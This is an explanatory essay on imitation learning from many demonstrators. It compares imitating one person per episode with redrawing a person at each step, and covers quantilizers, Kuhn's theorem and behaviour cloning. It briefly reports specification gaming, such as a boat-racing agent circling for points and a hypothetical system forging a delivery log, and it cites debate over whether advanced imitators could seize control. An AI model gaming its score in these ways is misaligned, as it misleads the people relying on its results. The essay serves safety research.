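# Imitating one person for a whole episode or a fresh person at each step

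## Acting as a human would when humans differ

In imitation learning, a machine-learning system learns how to act from recordings of people doing a task. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to show than to define, as in driving a car or holding a conversation. Some AI safety researchers like it because a machine that does roughly what people do, about as often as they do it, should very rarely do something terrible that people almost never do.

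But the recordings usually come from many people, who act differently. A designer has to decide whether the system should imitate one person for a whole drive or conversation, or may switch between people partway through. Switching can produce a sequence of actions that nobody in the recordings would have followed, even though somebody might well have taken each action.

### Why start from human behaviour

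The usual alternative to imitation is to write a formula that scores outcomes and let the machine search for whatever scores highest. But the formula is nearly always only a rough version of what the designer wants. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some well-known cases. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners got a high score by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, without ever finishing the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, because falling briefly counted as moving fast.

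Demonstrations help because people performing a task restrain themselves in many ways that nobody wrote down. A courier whose boss wants parcels delivered quickly will hardly ever forge the delivery log, even if the boss never forbade it. Carey therefore requires the teacher to demonstrate anything the teacher leaves out of the formula.

People disagree about how far this protects anyone from very capable machines. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a machine that takes each action as often as humans do would be very unlikely to manage it either. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation against six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could drive humanity extinct. David Krueger made one of these arguments in his forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, where he warned that a competent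 imitator of human decisions would have to learn a planning process of its own and might learn the wrong one. His argument is about imitation that goes wrong, whereas the difficulty with imitating many people would remain even if the machine copied every one of them perfectly.

### Quantilizers

A system that purely imitates people does no better on average than the people it copies. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between imitation and maximization. It starts from a base distribution, a trusted humanlike distribution over the available options. It ranks the options by the designer's formula and keeps the best-scoring fraction q, counting each option in proportion to how often people choose it. Then it picks at random from the remaining options, in the same proportions as people do. With q = 1, a quantilizer is a plain imitator. As q shrinks towards zero, it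 becomes a maximizer restricted to things people sometimes do.

Suppose a program decides how to send a parcel, and the formula uses the arrival time in the delivery log. The scores and frequencies below are invented.

| Option | Score | How often people choose it | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge the log | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Motorway | 70 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0 |
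| Main road | 50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Side streets | 40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Forging the log and taking the motorway together make up exactly the top tenth of human choices. The quantilizer discards the rest and divides the two remaining probabilities by 0.1 so that they add up to one. With q = 0.2, it would also keep part of the main road's probability, giving forging 0.05, the motorway 0.45 and the main road 0.50.

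The guarantee follows from that division. Write D(a) for the probability of option a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps at most all of D(a) and divides what it keeps by q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people. Here 1/q is 10, and forgery reaches that limit, rising from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. That rate is uncomfortably high, but it is well below that of the maximizer, which forges the log every time.

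The same bound also applies to harm. Suppose a forged log does 500 units of damage that the formula leaves out, and the other options do none. People then cause 5 units on average, the quantilizer 50 and the maximizer 500. In general, if the hidden damage averages k under the base distribution, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. The method is appealing mainly because the designer doesn't need to know which option is harmful.

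The bound holds only if the formula's omissions hide harm and never benefits. Carey shows that if they can also hide benefits of any size, no strategy except plain imitation has a guarantee. Human behaviour might then look acceptable on average only because a large hidden benefit in one option offsets a large hidden harm in another, and the quantilizer may discard the beneficial option and keep the harmful one. Carey also warns that a real system can do worse than the bound, because it has only a sample of human behaviour and a network that approximates the distribution it should draw from.

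The discussion so far takes the base distribution as given. This is harmless in the parcel example because the program makes only one choice, so a count of what people choose is enough. Most tasks involve more than one choice, and for those a count may not be enough.

### Steps, episodes and the people behind them

In longer tasks, a step is one decision, in which the system sees its situation and acts once. An episode is a run of steps from start to end, such as one drive or one conversation. A trajectory is the full record of situations and actions in one episode. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a cautious driver and a reckless driver have different policies even if they do the same thing at a particular crossing. A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour the system learns to imitate.

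A quantilizer ranks options, and in a task with many steps an option could be a single action, a whole trajectory or a whole policy. Carey uses whole policies, and the formula scores each one over a complete episode. The choice affects how useful the 1/q guarantee is.

Whatever the options are, the human distribution over them has to come from particular people, who may differ. Carey's data give a small example from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that a player moves by controlling three joints. Carey recorded 1,462 trajectories and a student volunteer recorded 2,273, with one player controlling the robot throughout each trajectory. If the two players had different habits, there are two answers to what a human would do with the joints at a given moment in the middle of a hop. Pooling the recordings gives a mixture of those answers, weighted towards the student. The mixture describes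 the pooled data well but may not describe either player, and a robot that followed Carey's habit for one movement and the student's for the next might hop like neither of them.

So "what a human would do" leaves two things open. It doesn't settle which human, and it doesn't settle for how long.

### The name question

Both gaps came up in an online discussion in 2019. Michael Cohen, who wrote the 2025 defence of imitation with Hutter, opened it with a post titled *Just Imitate Humans?*. He proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, video and audio, and letting them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes would be the actions, and everything that reached them between keystrokes would be the observations. A learning system would then learn the group's policy. Cohen wanted to know whether many copies of such an imitation, running much faster than people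 think, could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Even a single household contains several people, and Cohen expected them to take turns at the computer. One commenter asked for a more intuitive picture of what the system would be. Would it imitate specific individuals, or some kind of average? (The commenter was very probably Wei Dai. The commenter mentions having written a separate post about counterfactual oracles, a way of training question-answering systems on randomly chosen episodes, and Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains exactly that.)

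Cohen answered that with data from many groups, the system would sample one group and act like it for some interval, which an algorithm could set. He thought this would let the system learn from everybody without distortion from averaging, because at any moment it would be acting like some actual group.

The commenter was not satisfied. Cohen had also written that the imitations would output actions with about the same probabilities as humans, which the commenter thought could mean several things formally. The probabilities might depend on everything the system had seen and done so far, only on what it had seen, or on just part of that. The system might pick one random human to imitate all the time, or a new one for each action, in which case it might give a different name each time you asked "What's your name?"

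Asking a system for its name several times can show whether it imitates one person or draws a new person for each reply. If a thousand people each give their name once, the names occur with certain frequencies, and a system that draws a new person for each reply can match those frequencies exactly. Checking its replies one at a time against the human data would find nothing wrong. But if asked three times in a row, the system might answer Maria, then Tom, then Ahmed, which hardly any of the thousand people would do.

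Cohen replied in *Just Imitate Humans?* that he would put all the households' interactions into one long record, with a number before each observation to identify the household that received it. An operator who wanted the system to respond like household 2 would put a 2 before the next observation. The system could still generalize from everyone's behaviour. The name would change between households, and within a household it would change as often as the members swapped places at the keyboard.

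If Maria really has got up and Tom has sat down, "Tom" is the right answer, and a system that kept saying "Maria" would be the worse imitation. A change of name is a mistake only when the person hasn't changed. The designer wants the system to copy when people in the real household stay and when they switch, and a table of how often each name occurs doesn't show this.

The labels identify which human to imitate, at least down to the household, provided that somebody recorded who was who. Cohen left the length of the interval open, saying only that an algorithm could specify it. The commenter also worried that the training data might contain no conversations about people's childhoods. Cohen expected a good enough imitation to have childhood memories, which would be false because the system never lived through anything. The commenter asked how it would come up with plausible memories and whether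 it would still have the same ones later. Cohen said he did not know what kind of computation would produce them, but he expected training to weed out models that failed to produce them where the predictions required it. The commenter also pointed out that two draws might disagree about the state of the world, such as today's weather, which is a separate problem from disagreeing about who is speaking.

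A name makes the switch easy to notice. But most differences between people are matters of degree, such as how much risk they take or how long they will wait, and one action reveals very little about these differences.

### Bold and careful drivers

Suppose a car has to cross a series of junctions where it doesn't have the right of way. At each one it sees the same kind of gap in the traffic and can either go or wait. The system controlling the car has learned from recordings of many drivers, half of them bold and half careful. A bold driver goes with probability 0.9, and a careful driver goes with probability 0.1.

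Each junction is a step and the whole drive is an episode. The population has only two policies, bold and careful, which differ in a single number, and each driver keeps the same one for the entire drive. Given a driver's temperament, waiting at one junction doesn't change how likely they are to wait at the next. The recordings have no labels showing which drivers are bold and which are careful.

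At the first junction, the car can pick a driver at random from this population and do what that driver would do. Before it reaches the second, its designer must decide whether the car keeps the same driver, picks again from the whole population, or treats its action at the first junction as evidence of which kind of driver it is imitating.

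## Four ways to draw the person, and when they agree

Before the second junction, the car can choose which driver to imitate in four ways. It can keep the first driver, pick a new one from the whole population, pick only from the kind of drivers who tend to end up where the car now is, or pick using past actions as evidence. These options differ in how much the system carries over from earlier steps.

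### The four definitions

Let z denote a demonstrator and p(z) that person's share of the population. A state s is the situation at one step, and π(a | s, z) is the probability that person z takes action a in state s. Recordings usually show what somebody did but not who did it, so z is a latent demonstrator, an imagined person behind the behaviour.

The probability of a trajectory τ = s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ, aₙ is the product of two factors, one for the states and one for the actions. The state factor, E(τ), is the probability of the first state times the probability of each later state given the state and action just before it. E(τ) is the same for all four ways of drawing the person, because the person the car imitates affects the traffic only through the car's actions. In the next four formulas, which differ in how they write the action factor, Σ adds over people and Π multiplies over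 steps.

A fixed draw chooses one demonstrator at the start and acts as that person to the end of the episode:

P(τ) = E(τ) × Σ p(z) Π π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

Real recordings are produced this way, because the same person drives from the first junction to the last. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) also models demonstrations this way, drawing z once before each run. The fixed draw is therefore the natural standard for judging the other three.

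A history-based draw picks somebody afresh at each step, but weights people by how well they fit everything seen and done so far:

P(τ) = E(τ) × Π [ Σ wₜ(z) π(aₜ | sₜ, z) ]

The weight wₜ(z) starts as p(z). After each step, the system updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight by the probability that z would have taken the action the system just took, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.

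A state-based draw also picks afresh, but weights people by how often they are in the present state, whatever came before:

P(τ) = E(τ) × Π [ Σ dₜ(z | sₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ, z) ]

Here dₜ(z | s) is z's share among the demonstrators who are in state s at step t of their own episodes.

A blind redraw picks from the whole population every time and ignores the past altogether:

P(τ) = E(τ) × Π [ Σ p(z) π(aₜ | sₜ, z) ]

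In the formula for the fixed draw, Σ is outside Π, so each person must account for all the actions. In the other three formulas, Σ is inside Π, so a different person can account for each action.

A system can redraw the person at every step without containing an explicit list of people. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that choosing a person at random by weight and then acting as that person gives the same action probabilities as sampling directly from the weighted average of people's action probabilities. A network that samples each action from this average therefore redraws the person each time, even if its designer never thought about people.

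### Three identical junctions

Take the equal mix of bold drivers (who go with probability 0.9) and careful ones (0.1) through three junctions that look exactly alike.

Averaged over drives, all four ways of drawing the person give a probability of 0.5 for going at each junction. For the blind redraw, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1. The state-based draw uses the same numbers, because both kinds of driver reach every junction in the same state, so the state can't be used to tell them apart. With the fixed draw, the probability is 0.9 throughout half the drives and 0.1 throughout the other half. With the history-based draw, the probability of going at the second junction is 0.82 if the car went at the first and 0.18 if it waited, which again averages 0.5.

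The differences appear in whole drives. Under the fixed draw, the probability of going at all three junctions is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.365.

Under the blind redraw it is 0.5³ = 0.125, about a third as much.

The history-based draw also gives 0.365, but through a different calculation. At the first junction there is no history, so the probability of going is 0.5. A bold driver is nine times as likely to go as a careful one, so after one "go" the odds are nine to one that the driver is bold. The probability of going again is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second "go" the odds are 81 to 1, so the probability of going at the third junction is 0.89. The probability of going at all three is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365.

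| Junctions at which the car goes | Fixed draw, history-based draw | State-based draw, blind redraw |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Two | 0.135 | 0.375 |
| One | 0.135 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.365 | 0.125 |

Mixed drives, in which the car goes at some junctions and waits at others, make up 27% of drives in the middle column and 75% in the right-hand one. Real drivers produce some mixed drives, since even a bold driver waits now and then, so a single mixed drive doesn't show that the system changed drivers. But the system produces far too many of them. If bold drivers always went and careful drivers always waited, no real drive would be mixed, but the blind redraw would still produce mixed drives 75% of the time.

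### Why drawing at every step can be harmless

The fixed draw and the history-based draw match for any population and any number of steps. The proof uses only the chain rule, which gives the probability of a sequence as the product of each item's probability given the items before it.

Let Mₜ be the fixed draw's factor for the first t actions:

Mₜ = Σ p(z) π(a₁ | s₁, z) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ, z), with M₀ = 1.

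The history-based weights are the same products, rescaled to add up to one:

wₜ(z) = p(z) π(a₁ | s₁, z) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁, z) / Mₜ₋₁.

Multiply this weight by π(aₜ | sₜ, z) and add over people. The numerator becomes Mₜ, so the history-based draw takes action aₜ with probability Mₜ / Mₜ₋₁. Over a whole episode these ratios multiply to

(M₁ / M₀) × (M₂ / M₁) × … × (Mₙ / Mₙ₋₁) = Mₙ,

because everything between the first denominator and the last numerator cancels. Mₙ is exactly the action factor in the formula for the fixed draw, and E(τ) is the same for both, so every trajectory has the same probability. For the drivers who go each time, M₁, M₂ and M₃ are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365, and their successive ratios are the 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 above.

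Strauch and Veinott showed in *A property of sequential control processes* (1966) that for any random choice of rule at the start, there is a single rule that gives the whole process the same probabilities. They concluded that randomizing at the start adds nothing new.

So drawing a new person at every step does no harm in itself. The drivers drawn during one drive might be bold, then careful, then bold again, but nobody watching the car could tell, because its actions have the same probabilities as if one driver had been drawn for the whole drive. Similarly, once a system has answered "Maria" when asked its name, everyone with another name has a weight of zero, so it will keep answering "Maria" (assuming that people give their names truthfully). If the population contains two Marias, the system may switch between them until it does something that only one of them would do, which reduces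 the other's weight to zero.

The proof also covers people whose actions depend on what they remember. For example, a driver might go because she has waited at the last two junctions and is fed up. In that case, we replace π(aₜ | sₜ, z) with the probability that z takes the action given everything that has happened to z so far, and the cancellation works as before.

But the weights have to be exact and account for the system's own past actions as well as what it has seen. The proof also holds only if z stands for habits alone. If z includes something the person knew about the world, such as a closed road ahead, the system may treat its own turn as evidence that the road is closed, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

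### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn proved a closely related result about games in 1953. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action for every occasion on which the player might have to move. A player can randomize in two ways. In a mixed strategy, the player picks a complete plan at random before play starts and sticks to it. In a behaviour strategy, the player picks an action at random on each occasion, independently of the other picks. Mixed strategies correspond to the fixed draw, and behaviour strategies to drawing at every step.

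Kuhn's theorem is that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy without changing the probability of any outcome of the game. Perfect recall means that players remember everything they knew and chose at earlier moves. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a player's experience as the sequence of situations faced and actions taken. By their definition, a player has perfect recall if any two histories the player cannot tell apart contain the same experience.

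The proof in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) constructs the behaviour strategy explicitly. The probability of an action is the total probability of all the plans that lead to it and include it, divided by the same total for the player's previous action. This is the same ratio as Mₜ / Mₜ₋₁.

Kuhn's mixed strategies choose randomly among plans that leave nothing to chance. A bold driver behaves somewhat randomly at each junction, but this is equivalent to choosing randomly among such plans. With three junctions there are eight plans, and a bold driver follows "go, go, wait" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Sakos uses the same multiplication to prove the theorem's other half, that every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy. A lemma in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) applies the idea to policies that depend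 only on the state and the step. Averaged over bold and careful drivers, "go, go, go" and "wait, wait, wait" each have a share of 0.365, and the six plans that combine going and waiting each have a share of 0.045.

The blind redraw is also equivalent to a fixed draw from a made-up population in which each of the eight plans has a share of one eighth. So showing that a system commits to one complete plan at the start and never departs from it doesn't establish that it imitates a real person. The system must also choose each plan as often as real people do.

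Kuhn's theorem holds in both directions, although Foo and Schipper (2025) note in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most major textbooks give only one. Kuhn also proved that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game must have perfect recall. A player without perfect recall therefore has some mixture of plans that randomizing at each move cannot reproduce.

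The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* give an example in which a player chooses left or right twice, and by the second choice has forgotten the first. The mixed strategy is to play left-left half the time and right-right the other half. Suppose a behaviour strategy goes left with probability x the first time and y the second. To match the mixed strategy, it must never play left-right, so x(1 − y) must be zero. Then either x = 0, which rules out left-left, or y = 1, which rules out right-right, so no behaviour strategy can match it. For the same reason, a car that cannot remember what it did at the last junction cannot reproduce the bold and careful drivers.

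Piccione and Rubinstein describe a worse kind of forgetting in their absentminded driver. Before setting off, he plans his trip home, which requires taking the second exit from the motorway. Getting home is worth 4, the first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart and won't remember whether he has already passed one. Without randomizing, he can only plan to exit at every opportunity or never to exit, and neither gets him home. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and averages 1.25. He does best by exiting with probability 1/3 at each exit, which averages 4/3.

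Here a random choice at each step produces an outcome that no complete plan can produce. Voorneveld (2015), in *Extensive form games*, uses the example to show that the equivalence fails both ways. A driver who tosses one coin in the bar and sticks to the result ends up in the disastrous area half the time, in the motel half the time, and never at home. A driver who randomizes at each exit can't reproduce those odds, because any mixture of exiting and continuing sometimes gets him home. Getting home is good for the driver, but an imitator of people who each follow a fixed plan would then be doing something none of them does.

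### What a memoryless policy can still get right

A system with no memory of the past can still match people at each separate step. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved that for any policy, even one that depends on the past, there is a memoryless policy with the same probability of each state and action at each time. A memoryless policy here depends only on the present state and the step number. The result appears as a corollary in Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent acting in a world step by step. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) restates the corollary in full.

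The memoryless policy that does this is the state-based draw. Suppose that at some step it is in each state as often as people are. By definition, it takes each action in a state as often as the people in that state do, so each pair of state and action is as common as it is among people. The next state depends only on that pair, so the state frequencies also match at the next step. They match at the first step, so they match at every step.

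Derman and Strauch assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If another driver remembers that the car cut in earlier and now refuses to give way, the assumption fails unless the state includes that memory. The policy may also have to depend on the step number, because the people who reach a state at step 2 can differ from those who reach it at step 20.

The theorem covers each step separately and puts no constraint on how the actions at different steps go together. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes a version of it as giving the "same process distribution", but the equation that follows concerns one state and one action at a time. Strauch co-wrote both of the 1966 results, which differ in how much of the past the rule can use. A rule that can use the whole past reproduces the whole process, while one that can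 use only the present state and the step reproduces the distribution of states and actions at each step.

The blind redraw doesn't achieve even that, except in special cases like the three identical junctions. Suppose a car that goes at one junction is in the fast lane at the next, and a car that waits is in the slow lane. Each driver behaves the same in either lane. At the second junction, 90% of drivers in the fast lane are bold, so a car there goes with probability 0.82 under the state-based draw, as it does with real drivers. Under the blind redraw, the probability is 0.5. Half of all cars are in the fast lane at the second junction, so the share of all cars that are in that lane and go is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 for both real drivers and the state-based draw, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the blind redraw.

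The lane also serves as a short memory, since it shows what the car did at the previous junction. With lanes, the car under the state-based draw goes at all three junctions with probability 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.336. This is much closer to the true 0.365 than the 0.125 without lanes, and mixed drives fall from 75% to 33%. The probability is still too low because, at the third junction, the lane doesn't show what the car did at the first. If the car had a display listing all its past actions, and the designer counted the display as part of the state, the state-based draw would become the history-based draw and the gap would close.

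Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) show in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that when a score adds up points for each state and action, its average depends only on how often those pairs occur. (Non-Markovian here means depending on the past as well as on the present state.) For example, the car goes an average of 1.5 times per drive over three junctions, whichever way the system draws the person. The average score can change only if the score depends on how actions combine, such as when going three times in a row is more than three times as bad as going once.

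### What behaviour cloning learns

Behaviour cloning, the most common method of imitation, also produces the state-based draw. It trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form, in which engineers first split the recordings into separate pairs of state and action. After that, the data no longer show which pairs came from the same drive or the same driver.

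With unlimited data, the training minimizes the KL divergence between the recorded actions in each state and the network's own, as *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) sets out. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one distribution departs from another. If p is the distribution in the recordings and π is the network's, it is

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(a | s) ln [ p(a | s) / π(a | s) ],

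where Σ now adds over actions. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. An ideal network therefore takes each action exactly as often as the people who are in that state. If the state includes the step number, this is Derman and Strauch's memoryless policy.

At the junctions, this training favours a network that goes with probability 0.5, although no driver behaves that way. That network has a divergence of zero, while one that perfectly imitates a bold driver has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, at every junction. A perfect copy of a careful driver has the same divergence. More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, because zero is already the best possible result on the training task.

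In practice, engineers seldom include the step number, and this makes things worse. Lazzati and colleagues give an example with a row of n positions, where n is large. A demonstrator starts at a random position, chooses left or right once, and keeps moving that way, so it always reaches an end within n steps. A clone that sees only its position moves right from there as often as the demonstrators do. Near the right-hand end, almost all the demonstrators passing through are moving right, so the clone usually continues to the end. In the middle, equal numbers pass in each direction, so the clone goes back and forth. Its distance from the middle grows on average by a factor of e², about 7.4, over n steps, which isn't enough if it starts very close to the middle. The clone reaches an end within n steps with probability 1 − e⁻², about 86%.

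The theorem guarantees that a clone given the step number would succeed as often as the demonstrator. But the clone would still sometimes turn around on the way, which the demonstrator never does.

A clone can also go wrong with only one demonstrator, if that person's behaviour depends on the past. Lazzati and colleagues found that people using a simulated robot arm to open a drawer paused for several steps on reaching the handle. The picture hardly changes during the pause, so a clone that sees only the present has no way to track how long it has been waiting. Laroche and colleagues analyse this effect in isolation, using a policy that repeats one action a set number of times and then stops. If a person waits exactly nine steps and then moves, the matching policy with no memory or step number moves with probability 0.1 at each step. It waits nine steps on average, but one time in ten it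 doesn't wait at all.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that most imitation-learning policies for robots see only the latest one or two camera frames, while human demonstrators inevitably draw on earlier events and on preferences that the recordings don't show. To test how much this matters, they trained the same kind of robot policy on automated demonstrators with and without memory. When the demonstrators had memory, robots that saw only two frames did better if they carried out several actions before looking again. This advantage mostly disappeared when the demonstrators had no memory, and the best robots then looked again after every action.

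The harm from losing memory depends on the task. Lazzati and colleagues compared two ways for a robot to choose ten actions from a single look at the scene. In one, the robot sampled all ten together, as a sequence that a person might carry out. In the other, it sampled each action separately, according to how likely that action was on its own. On 90 simulated household tasks, sampling together succeeded 89.2% of the time and sampling separately 93.5%. On a harder task, hanging a tool, both succeeded 75.2% of the time. So getting each action right on its own was enough for these robots. But the trained policies rarely gave much probability to more than one distinct way of doing a task, so sampling separately had little chance to mix different ways together. The result probably wouldn't carry over to a population as divided as the bold and careful drivers.

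The obvious remedy is to give the network the whole history so that it learns the history-based draw directly. Zeng and colleagues found that with a long enough history, robots that took a new observation after every action did best. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies which use the history usually perform very poorly, and suspect that such policies need too much data. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues trained on at least 200 demonstrations, while Lazzati and colleagues' main benchmark has 50 per task.

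*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, any method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the episode to match the trajectories of an arbitrary demonstrator with memory. With S states and H steps, (S − 1)^(H − 1) − 1 recorded trajectories are too few in some cases. For 11 states and 7 steps, that is 999,999. In these cases, the demonstrator's last action can depend in any way on the path up to then, so what happens after one path gives no information about any other.

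The bold and careful drivers are much easier. Each "go" multiplies by nine the odds that the driver is bold, and each "wait" divides them by nine, so the order of events doesn't matter. The car only has to track how many more times it has gone than waited, and that number is enough to reproduce the history-based draw exactly.

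## Which harms each way of drawing makes likely

Even when the averages match, different ways of drawing the driver produce different drives, and some kinds of harm depend on that difference. Some harms take only one bad act. Others require a person to keep behaving badly for a while, or arise when two people's reasonable actions are dangerous in combination.

Suppose 1 person in 100 is reckless at every step, the other 99 never are, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The system only imitates, and nothing selects for a high score. Under the fixed draw, 99% of episodes contain no reckless steps, and every step is reckless in the other 1%. Under the blind redraw, each step has a 1% chance of being reckless, so about 37% of episodes contain no reckless steps, 37% contain one, 18% contain two and 8% contain more.

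The expected number of reckless steps is 1 in both cases. So if each reckless step did a small, separate amount of damage, like a scratch on the paintwork, the average damage would be the same. For other harms, the two draws can give very different results. The history-based draw always gives the same results as the fixed draw, while the state-based draw can match either the fixed draw or the fresh draw at each step.

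### One irreversible act

Suppose that a single reckless step does permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records. Under the fixed draw this happens with probability 1%, the chance of picking the reckless person at the start. Under the blind redraw, the system avoids it only by picking somebody harmless 100 times running, so the probability of damage is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%.

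This comparison depends heavily on recklessness being a trait of particular people. If all 100 people were reckless at a random 1% of their steps, it wouldn't matter who the system imitated, and the fixed draw would give 63%, the same as the blind redraw. If only one person in 100 were ever reckless, and only at 1% of steps, the fixed draw would give 0.63% and the blind redraw 1.0%, a difference that would hardly justify redesigning a system.

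Real harm is concentrated in a few people, though less sharply than in the example. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, followed 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. The 1.0% with three or more violent crime convictions accounted for 63.2% of all such convictions. The match with the 63% above is a coincidence. But even this group averaged only six convictions each over many years, and another 2.9% of the population, with one or two convictions each, accounted for the rest. One reckless person in 100 is therefore plausible, but making that person reckless at every step is an exaggeration to simplify the arithmetic.

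Medical data allow a more direct comparison between persistent people and random draws. Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, counted the claims paid on behalf of 881,876 US physicians from 2014 to 2018. They also simulated claims falling on physicians at random, at each state's average rate. If a physician's five years are an episode, the simulation corresponds to the blind redraw.

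| Physicians with | Actual number | Number if claims fell at random |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim | 33,589 | about 41,000 |
| Three or more claims | 883 | 16 |

When claims were assigned at random, more physicians had at least one, but almost none had three. The simulation assigned about 6% more claims in total than physicians really had, which explains part of the difference in the first row but almost none of it in the second. Persistent differences between physicians could come from specialty rather than carelessness, since surgeons face more claims than most physicians. The national data don't record specialty, but in Illinois, where the researchers could separate high-risk from lower-risk specialties, past claims predicted future ones in both groups.

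### Five reckless steps in a row

Other harms require persistence. An embezzler may have to falsify one record after another, and a driver who tailgates only for a moment usually doesn't crash. Suppose that damage occurs only after five reckless steps in a row. Under the fixed draw, the probability is still 1%, because the reckless person, once drawn, acts recklessly at every step. Under the blind redraw, the probability that any given five consecutive steps are all reckless is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. Such a run could start at any of 96 steps, so the probability for the whole episode is about 1 in 100 million.

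The blind redraw wins here by an enormous margin, because the person who would have done the damage almost never gets a second turn.

Imitating one person for a whole episode can cause trouble even when that person is very careful. *Congestion analysis of unsignalized intersections* (Abhishek, Boon and colleagues, 2018) models cars queuing on a side road to cross a main road. In one example, 90% of drivers need a 4-second gap in the traffic and 10% need a 34-second gap. Drivers keep the same requirement throughout in one version of the model and redraw it for every new gap in another. The average requirement is 7 seconds in both.

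With 360 cars an hour arriving at random on the main road, their formulas give a capacity of about 108 side-road cars an hour if each driver always requires the same gap, and 555 if drivers redraw their requirement at every gap. A driver who always needs 34 seconds has to look at 30 gaps on average to find one long enough, while everybody behind waits. With redrawing, the same driver will probably need only 4 seconds at the next gap. In a shorter paper with the same main title, Abhishek, Mandjes and colleagues (2018) describe persistent differences between drivers as the more realistic assumption. A car that imitated a newly drawn driver at every gap would therefore clear the junction much faster than people do. A traffic planner who used such cars to predict human queues would overestimate the capacity fivefold.

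### A bold start and a careful finish

Suppose that half the drivers are bold and always go, and half are careful and always hold back. At each junction, a driver first decides whether to enter or wait at the line, and a moment later whether to move or stay put. The dangerous combination is to enter and then stop in the middle.

No real driver in this population enters the crossing and then stops in the middle. Bold drivers enter and carry on, and careful drivers never enter, so the fixed draw never stops in the middle either. The blind redraw picks a bold driver for the first decision with probability 0.5 and a careful one for the second with probability 0.5, so it stops in the middle in a quarter of all crossings, counting those it declines to enter. With the milder drivers from the earlier example, who go with probability 0.9 or 0.1 at each decision, the fixed draw enters and then stops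 in 9% of cases, against 25% for the blind redraw.

The car is safe if it either keeps going or stops at the line. Neither driver is reckless, so removing reckless people from the data wouldn't help.

Braking can cause harm once a car is committed to a turn. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), from the robotaxi company Cruise, describes a driverless car that had begun a left turn across oncoming traffic. It predicted that a speeding car in the right-turn lane would turn into its path, and braked hard inside the junction. The other car went straight on and hit it. Police put most of the fault on the other driver, and Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 of these turns. A safety feature called the reflexive planner had made the car brake, which Cruise maintained was the less dangerous choice at the time. The car was not switching between imitated people, but it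 started to cross and then stopped, as a car that did switch might.

### What the state records

The risks of the state-based draw depend on what the designer includes in the state.

If the state includes a flag showing whether the irreversible act has already happened, the probability of damage stays at 1%. The system picks the reckless person with probability 1% at the first step. In the recordings, that person commits the act at the first step and afterwards appears only with the flag up, so everyone who still has the flag down is harmless. If the system gets through the first step safely, it therefore imitates only harmless people from then on. Without the flag, the reckless person makes up 1% of the people in the same state at every step, and the probability of damage rises to 63%.

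The flag works almost as well if the state omits the step number, as it usually does in behaviour cloning. For every 100 people, the recordings contain 100 examples of the first step with the flag down and 99 of each of the 99 later steps, which makes 9,901 in total. The reckless act occurs in only one of them. A clone that commits the act with probability 1/9,901 at each step has a 1.0% chance of committing it within 100 steps.

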